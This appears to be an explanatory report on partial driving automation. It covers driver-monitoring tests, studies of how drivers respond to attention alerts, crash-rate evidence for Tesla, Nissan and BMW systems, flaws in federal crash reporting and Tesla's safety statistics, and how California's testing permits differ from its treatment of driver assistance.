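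Both Ford systems met every requirement for attention reminders, but the test does not show whether a car adds up short glances, because the test driver looks down continuously until the test ends. This explains how the systems could pass despite the San Antonio crash. They also came close to full marks on monitoring, but they failed to detect that the driver's hands were occupied, which matters for a crash like the one in Philadelphia. The IIHS rated both systems "poor" overall. It also penalizes them because BlueCruise will run with emergency braking switched off.

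The IIHS expected rapid improvement, since each category had at least one system that did well and software updates could fix some of the faults. It does not seem to have published a second round, so its only public ratings of this kind describe software that is now almost three years old, and some of those cars have probably changed a good deal. Its best-known awards do not depend on these ratings. The IIHS gave the Tesla Model Y the higher award, Top Safety Pick+, on criteria that cover crash protection, headlights and crash prevention (*Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards*, 2026).

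### What drivers learn from the alerts

An alert is meant to bring a driver's attention back to the road, but drivers can also learn from it how long they can look away. To study this, Mueller and colleagues gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a Model 3 for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 alerts, or one every 3.2 miles.

The NTSB quotes that rate as the frequency of warnings for taking hands off the wheel. But about half of the alerts came while a hand was on the wheel, so the rate overstates how often drivers broke the rule. The number of alerts also varied greatly between drivers.

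| Autopilot alerts per 1,000 miles | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ended at the silent first stage | 262 | 331 |
| Went further | 4.2 | 1.5 |

Drivers learned to respond before the tones began, ending first-stage alerts about 0.4 seconds sooner in week 4 than in week 1, but they also paid less attention. In the seconds around these alerts, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. Drivers also spent more of that time looking away and doing things unrelated to driving. The share of alerts that began with a hand on the wheel fell from 80% to 43%, so the alerts were more often justified in week 4.

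Each alert modestly reduced the time drivers spent with both hands off the wheel. On average, they had both hands off for 48% of the ten seconds before a first-stage alert and 35% of the ten seconds after it. IIHS president David Harkey said that drivers who learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that.

Lockouts seem to have had a stronger effect, though the evidence is thin. They fell from nine in the first week to four in the second, two in the third and one in the fourth. Owners in an earlier survey also found lockouts far more unpleasant than reminders, which they considered only mildly annoying. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline may mostly reflect a change in that person's behavior. The same driver tried to switch Autopilot back on after three of the lockouts, once within two seconds.

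The study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, and no comparison group that drove without alerts. The researchers coded behavior only in the seconds around alerts, and they had no usable record of drivers' glances for about a third of the alerts. The pattern is still plausible, because the most distracted group in Reagan and colleagues' study of Volvo's Pilot Assist was the one whose cars had updated attention reminders, although those drivers used the system far more than the others.

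### Designs that keep the driver involved

Alerts start only after the driver has stopped complying. The NTSB thinks it is better to design the system to keep drivers involved from the start. One way is cooperative steering, which lets the driver move the car within its lane without switching off lane centering.

The IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners. Ford's and Nissan's systems allowed cooperative steering, while GM's and Tesla's stopped lane centering when the driver steered. Each pair included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so the comparison is fairer.

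The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat. In one, a pickup towing a trailer weaved in and out of the next lane. Owners with cooperative systems were 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel while passing it. They were 40% less likely when the pickup drove along the lane line. On an empty road, the two groups were about equally likely to say this.

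Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers are reluctant to steer if they have to switch the system back on every time they do. This may be right, but the survey measured what people said they would do, not what they did. Buyers of the four makes may also differ in other ways. Most owners believed their system allowed shared steering whether or not it did, so if the design influenced them, the effect did not depend on their understanding it.

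The NTSB cites a 2024 paper by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura on systems that yield to a lighter touch from the driver. These systems hold the middle of the lane less exactly, and drivers rely on them less because they can feel the imperfection. If this is right, a carmaker that perfects its lane centering may make its customers worse supervisors, and there is a hint of this in the results from Volvo's steadier system. The benefit of reduced reliance applies only to systems that require hands on the wheel.

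Shared steering can also annoy drivers. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people overtake slower traffic in a simulator at about 31 mph. In some runs the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel continuously. In others the automation stopped steering as soon as the driver pushed hard enough, and resumed after the driver had let up for more than a second. In every automated run the car steered toward a motorcyclist without warning.

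The more drivers' steering force conflicted with the car's, the less they felt that the car understood their intentions. They disliked resistance and appreciated gentle guidance in the direction they already wanted to go. The researchers call their evidence preliminary because the participants were all between 23 and 36 and connected to one university. They studied how much control drivers felt they had and did not test which design prevents more crashes.

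Both crashed Fords had cooperative steering, but neither driver was using it. The San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver seems to have been resting her forearms on it. When a car can also drive hands-free, the driver can ignore the chance to help steer.

Limits on where and how fast a system will run protect people even when the driver is not watching. Ford allows hands-free driving only in Blue Zones, which keeps it off roads where trucks cross, as they did in Williston and Delray Beach. After Williston, the NTSB asked six carmakers to stop drivers from using partial automation in conditions it was not designed for. But Ford's hands-on mode is not restricted to Blue Zones. Road limits also don't prevent crashes into stopped cars on approved highways, which is what both Fords hit.

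A speed cap would have mattered more in Philadelphia. The NTSB infers that the cruise control mode that follows speed limits was off, because the Ford was going about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone and that mode allows at most 20 mph over the limit. Even with the mode on and set to its maximum, the car could have approached the stopped vehicles at 65 mph. By the earlier stopping-distance formula, it would then have needed about 160 feet to stop (19 before the brakes take effect and 141 while braking), compared with 81 feet at 45 mph. The NTSB wants Ford to set smaller margins over the limit that take account of traffic, the road and the system's abilities, and to make BlueCruise unavailable unless emergency braking is on.

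### Does monitoring prevent crashes?

The studies above measured glances, hands and answers to surveys. None showed whether better monitoring leads to fewer crashes. The IIHS says the safety effect of what the Tesla drivers learned is hard to measure. Shorter lapses should be less dangerous, but if they are frequent enough, the moments of attention between them may be too brief to help much.

There are good reasons to expect some benefit. The NTSB found inattention or distraction to be part of the probable cause in each of its earlier investigations of crashes involving partial automation. A driver who looks up sooner also has more time to act, which matters a lot because the gap to the vehicle ahead often keeps shrinking after a driver takes over, as Wang and Zhou found.

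But monitoring can only help when a sensor can detect the lapse. The drivers who crashed in Volvo's test-track experiment were looking at the obstacle, so a camera would have classed them as attentive. Having to keep their hands on the wheel did not help them either.

Crashes are too rare for a study of volunteers to show whether better monitoring prevents them. If it prevented one crash in five, a study would need about 350 crashes in cars without it and 280 in cars with it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard statistical calculation. Americans have roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles, so each group would have to drive about 180 million miles, while the Tesla drivers covered only about 12,000.

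Only carmakers and regulators have access to data on that many miles. Comparing brands with strict and lax monitoring would not be enough, because the brands also differ in their buyers, sensors and approved roads. A change in alerts across a whole fleet, such as the one Tesla made in its 2023 recall, is a better test if it is possible to tell which cars had the new alerts and whether the system was on.

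That information is often missing. US rules do not require a car to record whether partial automation was on, what alerts it gave or what its monitoring system detected. The NTSB needed Ford's help to read the gaze data from the Ford crashes, and Ford needed a special tool from the monitoring system's supplier. The NTSB says that without this help, neither its investigators nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on. It has asked NHTSA to make carmakers record automation use, alerts and monitoring data.

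## Do these systems reduce crashes?

Automatic emergency braking reduces rear-end crashes. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), an IIHS study, compared Nissan Rogues with and without it. On freeways, the cars with emergency braking and forward collision warning ran into the back of other vehicles 49% less often. Two earlier American studies, which covered several carmakers and all kinds of road, found reductions of 49% and 50%.

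Lane-keeping assist helps less. American studies estimate that it reduces the crashes it is meant to prevent, such as running off the road, by 7% to 12%. Cicchino's estimates were similar, 11% for the Rogue and 9% for BMWs, but too uncertain to establish any effect. Rogue drivers had to switch the feature on again for every trip, which probably reduced its benefit.

Partial automation works continuously, unlike these two backups, so it could in theory prevent emergencies. Adaptive cruise control tends to keep longer gaps than people do, and lane centering should keep the car away from the lane lines. Cicchino cites a field study of Cadillac drivers in which hard braking was less common with GM's Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions.

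Most partial automation can prevent few crashes because people use it mainly on freeways. In 2021, interstates carried 26% of American traffic but had only 10% of the crashes. Rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures on interstates made up 6% of all police-recorded crashes. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate miles, it could prevent at most 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those. Systems that also drive on city streets, such as Tesla's FSD, could prevent many more crashes but also have more chances to cause them.

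### The Nissan and BMW study

In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the IIHS's partner organization, looked for a benefit in insurance claims. Nissan Rogues with emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding adaptive cruise control or Nissan's partial automation system, ProPILOT Assist, made no further difference. On BMWs, partial automation also added nothing to the other features' benefit. But insurance claims come from every kind of road and include many parking-lot scrapes, so a benefit on freeways could be too small to show in the total.

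Cicchino used police records to re-examine the same vehicles, which were Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini models from 2013 to 2017. The carmakers listed the features on each car. She matched the cars to crashes in 17 states between 2013 and 2022 and to mileage that HLDI had estimated from odometer readings. She then used a statistical model to compare crashes per mile, controlling for state, driver age and sex, and model year. For the BMWs, she also controlled for vehicle model and any advanced headlights.

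She counted only crashes that partial automation might prevent. These were rear-end crashes in which the study car hit the vehicle in front, and lane departures in which it ran off the road or sideswiped a vehicle going the same way when the driver had not been changing lanes, merging or turning. She asked whether cars with partial automation did better than cars that had only emergency braking or only lane-keeping assist.

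Cicchino then repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where few drivers would have ProPILOT Assist on. Its lane centering doesn't work below 37 mph unless there is a vehicle ahead to follow. If the system was preventing crashes, the difference should have appeared on freeways and mostly disappeared on these roads.

| Crash rate of cars with partial automation, against cars with only the matching backup feature | Freeways | Slow streets |
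|---|---|---|
| Rogue, rear-end crashes | 26% lower (0 to 45% lower) | 43% lower (20 to 59% lower) |
| Rogue, lane departures | 25% lower (0 to 44% lower) | 31% lower (7 to 49% lower) |
| BMW, lane departures | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) | No significant difference |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had a larger advantage on slow streets than on freeways, so something other than the system was probably involved. Headlights may be part of the reason. The gap in lane departures on freeways was widest in the dark, at 43%, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better of two sets of headlights (IIHS, 2024). In other IIHS research, better headlights cut single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%, which isn't enough to explain the 43% gap. Headlights should also matter less for rear-end crashes, because the vehicle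 in front has its own lights. The people who paid extra for the system may have been more careful drivers.

Cicchino did not compare rear-end crashes among the BMWs because the comparison could not have separated the effect of adaptive cruise control from that of better emergency braking. The cars with adaptive cruise control or partial automation also had emergency braking that combined a camera with radar and, on some models, worked at any speed. The basic version worked only up to 35 mph.

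IIHS president David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats." The study supports only the weaker claim that nobody has demonstrated a safety benefit from the two systems it examined, one from Nissan and one from BMW. Both were early designs that required hands on the wheel, and neither company still sells its system in that form. The study also had few crashes to work with, including only 69 lane-departure crashes on freeways among Rogues with ProPILOT Assist.

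Cicchino also knew only whether a car had the system, not whether it was on, and many owners rarely use it. On 28% of the GM vehicles in one study, nobody had ever used Super Cruise. In the rest of the vehicles, it was on for an average of 40% of the miles driven on roads where it worked. In a trial of Volvo's system, it was on for an average of 8% to 20% of freeway miles, depending on the version.

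Low use makes any effect hard to detect, and the BMW result is compatible with both a perfect system and a dangerous one. Suppose BMW owners had their system on for 20% of their freeway miles. If it prevented every lane departure during those miles, the overall rate would fall by only 20%, which is well within the range in the table. At the other end of the range, a 17% higher overall rate would mean that the system nearly doubled the risk while it was on.

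The check on slow streets also has a weakness, because the odometer readings gave total miles, not miles on each type of road. If the owners with ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on freeways, they would have had fewer crashes on slow streets per total mile even if the system had no effect.

A 2022 study by Leslie and colleagues found no meaningful difference in freeway crashes between GM vehicles with and without Super Cruise. GM has since claimed 700 million hands-free miles without an at-fault crash. Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that this is not a crash rate, because it leaves out crashes in which GM did not consider its side to blame.

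### The federal crash reports

To study crashes that happened with a driver-assistance system on, researchers need a record that it was on. The main public source in the United States is the set of reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. A company must report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash met at least one of five conditions. According to the NTSB, the conditions are: someone died, someone went to a hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed a tow, or the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

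Companies used to have one day to report the first three kinds of crash and five days to report the others. Since an amendment in June 2025, they have had five days to report all of them. In both versions, the reporting period starts only when the company learns of the crash.

A manufacturer can take weeks to learn of a crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitor. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators asked about it. Ford's cars send data to the company, but not whether an airbag has deployed. The Philadelphia car automatically called 911 through the driver's phone. The crash data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on.

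Tesla's cars report most crashes automatically, and Tesla filed 2,439 reports from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85% of the total. No other carmaker filed more than 99, and nine filed fewer than ten each. Ford filed 35, three of them about fatal crashes.

Automatic reporting explains much of the gap but perhaps not all of it. Tesla listed data from the car as its source for 83% of its reports. Without those, about 415 would remain, close to the roughly 430 that all other companies filed combined. Tesla's owners may use driver assistance far more than other drivers do, or its systems may crash more often. The reports are not enough to tell these explanations apart because the order does not require companies to report how many miles their customers drive with the system on.

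Two US senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, made this complaint to NHTSA in June 2026. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), quotes the agency's caution that it has not adjusted its crash counts for exposure, such as miles traveled. NHTSA describes the order as a way to detect defects early, not to compare companies. It serves the first purpose reasonably well, since a handful of similar crashes can reveal a defect even when the crash rate is unknown.

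Death counts are just as hard to interpret. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, found a record 236 Tesla reports for crashes in July 2026, five times the monthly average up to the end of 2025. They included four fatal crashes that the public had not connected with Autopilot or FSD. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described further cases in November.

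Four fatal crashes in a month could be many or few, depending on how many miles the cars drove. The national average is very roughly one death per 100 million miles, so four would be about average for 400 million miles. In 2025, Tesla's more recent cars drove some 190 million miles a month on FSD in North America, and its older cars and Autopilot added an unknown number. Even over 400 million miles, four would be a poor result, because new cars on freeways should do much better than the national average. But the reports also include crashes that another driver caused and crashes in which the Tesla's driver had already taken over.

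Outside researchers have turned federal reports into crash rates for driverless cars. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read each crash description to judge whether an ordinary person would have reported the crash to the police, and obtained mileage from Waymo. They concluded that only 22% of the crashes definitely or possibly met that standard, so raw counts would have been badly misleading. Outside researchers cannot do the same for Tesla's driver assistance, because Tesla redacts crash details and the federal reporting order does not require mileage.

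Some crashes never reach the database. NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of 2021 models have an event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and similar measurements from the seconds around a crash. But the recorder isn't required to store whether partial automation was on, and the carmakers' own recording can fail. Ford suggested that the San Antonio car's module lost power, but this is doubtful because police video shows the hazard lights still flashing after the crash.

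The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses some crashes, and has asked NHTSA to require cars with Level 2 systems to notify their makers of any crash the order covers. Sixteen carmakers already offer automatic crash notification free on at least some of their 2024 models.

### How a useless system can look twice as safe

Even complete counts, divided by the right number of miles, can mislead. Imagine that drivers have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 4 per million on city streets, and that a new driver-assistance system has no effect on safety whatsoever. People like to use it on freeways, so 90% of the miles with the system on are freeway miles. When they drive manually, only 40% are. The two crash rates per million miles are

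assisted: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

manual: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8

The system looks more than twice as safe as a human driver, even though it has no effect on crashes. If it made crashes 50% more likely on every road, its crash rate would rise to 1.95, and it would still look 30% safer than manual driving.

The remedy is to compare crash rates on the same type of road, freeway or city. Noah Goodall did something similar for Autopilot in a 2024 paper. When he adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of freeway driving, the gap between the rates with and without Autopilot was smaller than Tesla had reported.

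The same problem can arise within a single type of road. A freeway is safer on a dry afternoon than on a wet night, and drivers often switch automation off when conditions get worse. They also use it less on curves, where cars are more likely to run off the road. Both habits add difficult miles to the manual total.

### Tesla against the average American driver

Tesla publishes the best-known claims that driver assistance prevents crashes. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, compared with one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. In July 2025 its chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, said that a car on FSD was ten times safer. That November the company changed its method to count only FSD and said it was about seven times safer. By February 2026 it had counted 830 major collisions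 in roughly 4.4 billion miles of FSD driving in the United States and Canada, or one per 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. It says it calculates the figure for the average American driver from different data, dividing the miles that all US vehicles travel by the number of vehicles in a federal sample of crashes in which at least one car needed a tow. The federal data don't separate highway from non-highway driving in a comparable way, so Tesla splits the result using the proportions in its own manually driven cars. The "U.S. average" for highways therefore depends partly on Tesla's own data.

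Reuters examined these claims in May 2026, in an investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026), and showed the method to 11 traffic-safety researchers, ten of whom called the resulting statistics misleading marketing. The main fault is that Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with everyone's tow-away crashes, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the comparison using airbag crashes on both sides, and Tesla's claimed factor of ten fell to about three. Two other researchers checked his calculation.

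Tesla still bases its sevenfold claim on the tow-away comparison. The same correction would reduce that figure to about two, which might be slightly too low because Tesla also counts crashes that trigger other restraints without an airbag.

A second fault is that Tesla's cars average 4.1 years old, while American vehicles overall average 12.8. "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car," Koopman told Reuters. Tesla also says that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year. That figure assumes that FSD Teslas replace every vehicle in the country, including trucks and motorcycles, and that each is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces.

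Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, but it defends the method on its website, saying that the tow-away sample comes closest to its own definition of the three federal databases it considered. One alternative covers only fatal crashes, and in the other about 72% of crashes involve only property damage. This is a reasonable argument for choosing the database, but it does not explain why Tesla used every crash in it when the database also records which ones set off airbags.

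Tesla adds that many crashes go unreported to the police, which makes the average driver look safer than they are. That is true, but crashes that set off an airbag presumably go unreported less often. Tesla's better argument is that the national average doesn't matter much, since the most direct test is to compare Teslas using FSD with Teslas that people are driving themselves.

### Teslas with the system on and off

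Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies supporting its application for European approval, makes that comparison for each type of road. It covers North America from January to October 2025, and Tesla checked the data with the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, over several months. The manual column below includes only cars with emergency braking and similar features.

| Major collisions per million miles | Manual | FSD | Difference |
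|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.213 | 0.118 | 45% lower |
| Arterial roads | 0.459 | 0.144 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector streets | 0.760 | 0.383 | 50% lower |
| Local streets | 0.999 | 0.597 | 40% lower |
| All roads together | 0.507 | 0.200 | 61% lower |

The last row, which adds up Tesla's figures, has the road-mix problem, because 63% of the FSD miles were on highways, against 46% of the manual miles. If manual drivers had driven the same miles as FSD on each type of road, at the manual crash rate for that road, they would have had about 752 major collisions. The FSD cars had 382, which is 49% fewer. The road mix therefore accounts for only some of the apparent benefit.

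This is much better evidence than the seven-times claim, and it is the largest benefit reported for a newer system on this scale. It is unclear how much of the 49% comes from FSD and how much from when it was used and who used it. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving complexity, and that the figures are not causal estimates.

The FSD figures come only from cars with Hardware 4, a recent generation of Tesla's onboard computer, while the manual group seems to include every Tesla with active safety features. Some of the benefit could come from the FSD cars being newer and less likely to crash even when driven manually.

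Tesla's rule for assigning crashes also favors FSD. It counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds before impact. If a driver takes over in a bad situation and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving, although NHTSA's order would require a report. This seems unlikely to cancel the whole benefit, because that would take some 370 extra crashes between 5 and 30 seconds after a takeover, nearly as many as Tesla counted altogether.

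Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla says it never received any data, because the impact had destroyed the car's equipment for sending it. This matters a lot when Tesla compares its crash figures with police records, which don't depend on the car sending data. It should matter less in comparisons with manually driven Teslas, which lose data in the same way.

Tesla reported that FSD's lane changes on highways led to 99% fewer minor collisions than drivers' own lane changes. Software might well be better at checking the next lane, but a difference that large suggests that the two groups of lane changes were not comparable. For instance, drivers sometimes swerve into the next lane to avoid a crash, and that would count as a manual lane change.

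The change from 2024 to 2025 provides some evidence that FSD itself has improved. With the same correction for road mix, the benefit was about 33% in 2024 and 49% in 2025. On local streets, the 2024 crash rates with and without FSD were nearly identical. If the benefit came entirely from drivers using FSD on easy stretches, it should have been about as large in 2024, unless drivers then became choosier. The share of FSD miles driven off highways rose, which suggests they did not. However, the 2024 estimate rests on only 106 crashes, and there was no improvement on highways.

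Former Tesla employees told Reuters that staff in a Utah office could see a display of how many miles FSD drove between driver interventions. One said the number "would go up and down like the stock market," with no consistent improvement. The crash rate could still be falling, because a driver who intervenes in time prevents a crash. Tesla's crash figures measure the software and the supervising driver together, so they don't show how often the software would crash without supervision.

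*Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports a later claim by Tesla that its European customers had 4.1 times fewer crashes over 63 million miles in five countries. That is a small sample, since at the American rate for manually driven Teslas it would contain only about 32 major collisions. The RDW told Reuters that it does its own testing and "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics," according to the Miami Herald.

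Tesla has not published a death rate for FSD, although it must report fatal crashes to NHTSA. Its customers had driven 8.2 billion miles with the system by February 2026. At the national average rate, about 80 people would die over that distance, which is enough deaths for a meaningful comparison between FSD and similar new cars on similar roads.

### What data would settle it

To test whether these systems reduce crashes, an outside researcher would need three things that no carmaker now publishes in full. The first is miles driven with the system on and off, divided by type of road and preferably by weather, light and traffic. The second is second-by-second system status before each crash, so that the researcher can choose the time window instead of accepting the company's. The third is a single definition of a crash, such as an airbag deployment, applied to every group in the comparison.

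The senators asked NHTSA to require most of this, including miles traveled, number of vehicles, crash severity, road type and operating conditions. Tesla says it cannot currently sort its fleet's data by conditions such as weather and time of day. Its inability to sort by time of day is surprising, because the company already tallies its collisions by date.

Even with better records, drivers would still choose when to use the system, which a randomized trial could account for. Tesla could offer three months of free FSD to randomly chosen owners who don't have it, then compare all their crashes with those of similar owners who did not get the offer. The trial would count crashes whether the system was on or off. Drivers' choices about when to use it would therefore not skew the comparison, and the results would include the effects of any carelessness it caused.

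Tesla could run such a trial. Suppose owners used FSD for 40% of their miles and it halved their severe crashes while it was on. Their severe crashes would then fall by a fifth overall, and detecting that would take about 350 crashes in the group without FSD. At the manual rate in the table, that group would need to drive about 690 million miles, which some 280,000 cars would cover in three months. The group with FSD would need as many cars. Tesla has more than three million on American roads.

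## Why do self-driving tests need permits when driver assistance does not?

In California, a company that tests a self-driving car on public roads needs a state permit, even if an employee sits at the wheel ready to take over. A carmaker that sells partial automation needs no such permit, although its software may do much the same thing and its customers have no special training. The federal government requires no advance permission for either. The difference comes from state law, mostly from how a state defines an autonomous vehicle.

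### Makers certify their own cars

Under a 1966 law, NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set tests that a car either passes or fails. Carmakers self-certify, meaning they declare that their cars comply and put a label on each one. NHTSA buys some cars, tests them, and can order a recall if they fail, but unlike European authorities, it does not approve models before they go on sale.

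No federal standard specifically governs partial automation, so carmakers don't have to certify how well lane centering follows a curve or whether the car detects that the driver has stopped watching. Existing standards mostly cover hardware. The brake standard, for example, sets how quickly a car must stop once its brakes come on. In a 2026 proposal, NHTSA wrote that whether the brakes come on at the right moment is "an independent question," as quoted in *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington. FMVSS 127 will fill this gap only for emergency braking.

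Self-driving cars have no federal performance standard either. A robotaxi converted from an ordinary car, with its steering wheel and pedals still in place, can meet every existing standard. Zoox, an Amazon company, had to request an exemption from parts of eight standards only because its robotaxi has no manual controls. NHTSA had not decided on the request by June 2026, according to Covington.

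States license drivers, register cars and write traffic laws. They have already examined the person responsible for driving an ordinary car, but a driverless car has nobody to examine. Some states therefore began to license the company instead, starting with Nevada, which passed the first such law in 2011. This explains why companies need permits for empty cars, but not why they need them when a licensed driver is supervising the test.

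### Who counts as a tester in California

California's 2012 law on autonomous vehicles defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a car without a person controlling or monitoring it. The law excludes cars with features such as adaptive cruise control, lane-keeping assist and emergency braking if those features still need a person to control or monitor the car. This exclusion covers partial automation, because a driver must monitor it.

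Taken literally, the exclusion would also cover most prototypes, since a self-driving car in development needs monitoring too. But the legislature clearly meant to regulate such tests, because the same law requires a test driver to sit in the driver's seat, watch the car and be able to take over. In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021), law professor Bryant Walker Smith offers a way to reconcile the exclusion with that intent. He argues that a prototype can already drive without a person but has not been shown to do so safely, like a child who can drive a car but perhaps not safely.

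The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has now written something close to this into its regulations. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the latest version of the testing rules, an autonomous vehicle is one "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Levels 3 to 5. Under the earlier rules, a car's status depended only on what its technology made it capable of. Having a person on board to monitor the car does not change its status. To decide whether a car qualifies, the DMV may use any relevant information, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and news coverage, so it does not have to accept the manufacturer's label.

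| | Self-driving test with a driver on board | Partial automation in a customer's car |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | DMV permit | None |
| Person at the wheel | Trained by the company, with a good driving record | Anyone with a license |
| Insurance | $5 million | The ordinary minimum, $60,000 for all injuries in one crash |
| Crash reports | To the state, even for minor damage, and to NHTSA | To NHTSA, for the more serious crashes |
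| Safety case | Required | None |

The requirements for drivers, insurance and crash reports date from the program's early years. The test driver can be an employee, a contractor or anyone else the company designates. Companies have had ten days to report a crash, and for years they also had to report every disengagement, and the DMV published those reports. A company needs a separate permit to test without anyone in the driver's seat, and another kind of permission to offer the service to the public. Members of the public may ride in a test car only for free.

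The safety case is newer. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The California DMV lists ten elements for it, including how the company tests its software, tracks maintenance and investigates incidents. All but two apply even when a driver is on board. Police officers can also issue the company a notice of noncompliance if one of its cars seems to have broken a traffic law while driving itself.

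Texas requires much less. A 2017 law allowed automated vehicles on its roads, with or without a person inside, if they were insured, could obey traffic law and had a recording device. It also stopped cities from adding their own rules. In 2025 the legislature required state authorization, but only for commercial service with no human driver. A company that tests with a person at the wheel still needs no state permit, so Texas treats test drivers and Tesla owners much the same.

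Federal investigators can still step in after crashes in a state like Texas. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, a robotaxi developer, over crashes there. According to Covington, the crashes involved changing lanes and responding to other vehicles and to stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

### California stops Uber

On December 14, 2016, Uber began picking up passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvo SUVs, each with an employee in the driver's seat. Uber had no permit, although 20 other companies had one and the fee was $150. It argued that the rules covered only cars that could drive with nobody monitoring them, and that its cars still needed monitoring. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the project, compared them to Teslas on Autopilot, whose owners needed no permit.

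The DMV replied that these were autonomous vehicles under test. A week later it revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, which required no permit. Uber obtained a California permit in March 2017.

Uber had a case on the wording of the exclusion alone. Smith, who criticized the company at the time, agreed that its cars resembled Teslas in some ways. In both, a human was supposed to supervise closely while the company collected data to develop a more automated system. But Uber called its cars self-driving, and Tesla did not then use that word for Autopilot. Uber also ran its cars to develop and demonstrate the technology, whereas Tesla owners drove theirs mainly to get somewhere. Uber's passengers wanted to get somewhere too, so the second distinction depends on the company's purpose. Uber had no plan to sell a supervised version and kept an employee in the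 car only until the software could drive without one.

### Tesla continues

In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of drivers Full Self-Driving Beta, an early version of its supervised system for city streets. The DMV asked how Tesla classified it. In letters that November and December, the company replied that the feature was Level 2 and listed things the software might not handle, including emergency vehicles, construction zones and debris on the road. It also wrote that it expected the final release of the city-streets feature to remain Level 2, so there was no self-driving product to test.

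The DMV accepted this. In March 2021 Tesla told the agency that 824 cars had the software and that employees were driving 753 of them. In January 2022, after videos showed dangerous driving and federal agencies opened investigations, the DMV wrote to Tesla that it was reconsidering. But it did not require Tesla to get testing permits for its customers, and by February 2023 the software was on about 360,000 cars nationwide. The DMV later brought a case against Tesla over its advertising.

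In July 2025, Tesla started a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area in which its own drivers supervised Full Self-Driving while carrying passengers. The service ran under a state permit for chauffeured cars, and no autonomous vehicle permit covered it. Apart from the quality of the software, it was very similar to what Uber had done in 2016, which made California's treatment of the two companies harder to reconcile.

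### Is it a test of a higher level?

The dispute is about which of Tesla's intentions counts. Widen and Koopman (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, argue that the beta was Level 3 or 4 technology, so Tesla broke California's rules by using selected customers to test it on public roads. They urge Tesla and the DMV to work together to qualify those customers as test drivers. The law lets a company designate test drivers who are not its employees.

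Smith reached a similar conclusion by giving the system two levels. Its functional level, what the developer assumes it can do now, was Level 2 because it needed constant supervision. Its aspirational level, what the developer hopes it will eventually do, was higher. Tesla had called the product "full self-driving" and labeled it a beta. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said internal testing could not cover every hardware configuration and condition, "hence public beta." Tesla also instructed users as a company might instruct a test driver, warning that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and telling them to be ready to act immediately.

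Both sides therefore agreed that the car needed a driver in 2021, and both could cite SAE J3016, the document that defines the levels. J3016 assigns a level to a feature according to its design intent, which the manufacturer defines, so no outside test can establish the level.

Koopman (2021) argues from J3016's section on design intent (8.2) that if Tesla means the feature to operate eventually without a driver, it is Level 4 even while it still needs one. Smith quotes another passage of J3016, under which "it is incorrect to classify" an automated driving feature as driver assistance "simply because on-road testing requires" supervision. That passage defeats the argument Uber made in 2016 but not Tesla's, because it applies only when a company is clearly testing an automated driving feature, which Tesla denied doing.

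Under J3016, the answer depends on whether Tesla's intention was what it told the DMV, which would support Tesla, or what it told the public, which would support its critics. The document has no procedure for deciding which it was. It was written as a vocabulary for engineers, who have little reason to understate what they are building, but a company does have a reason if choosing a lower level lets it avoid regulation.

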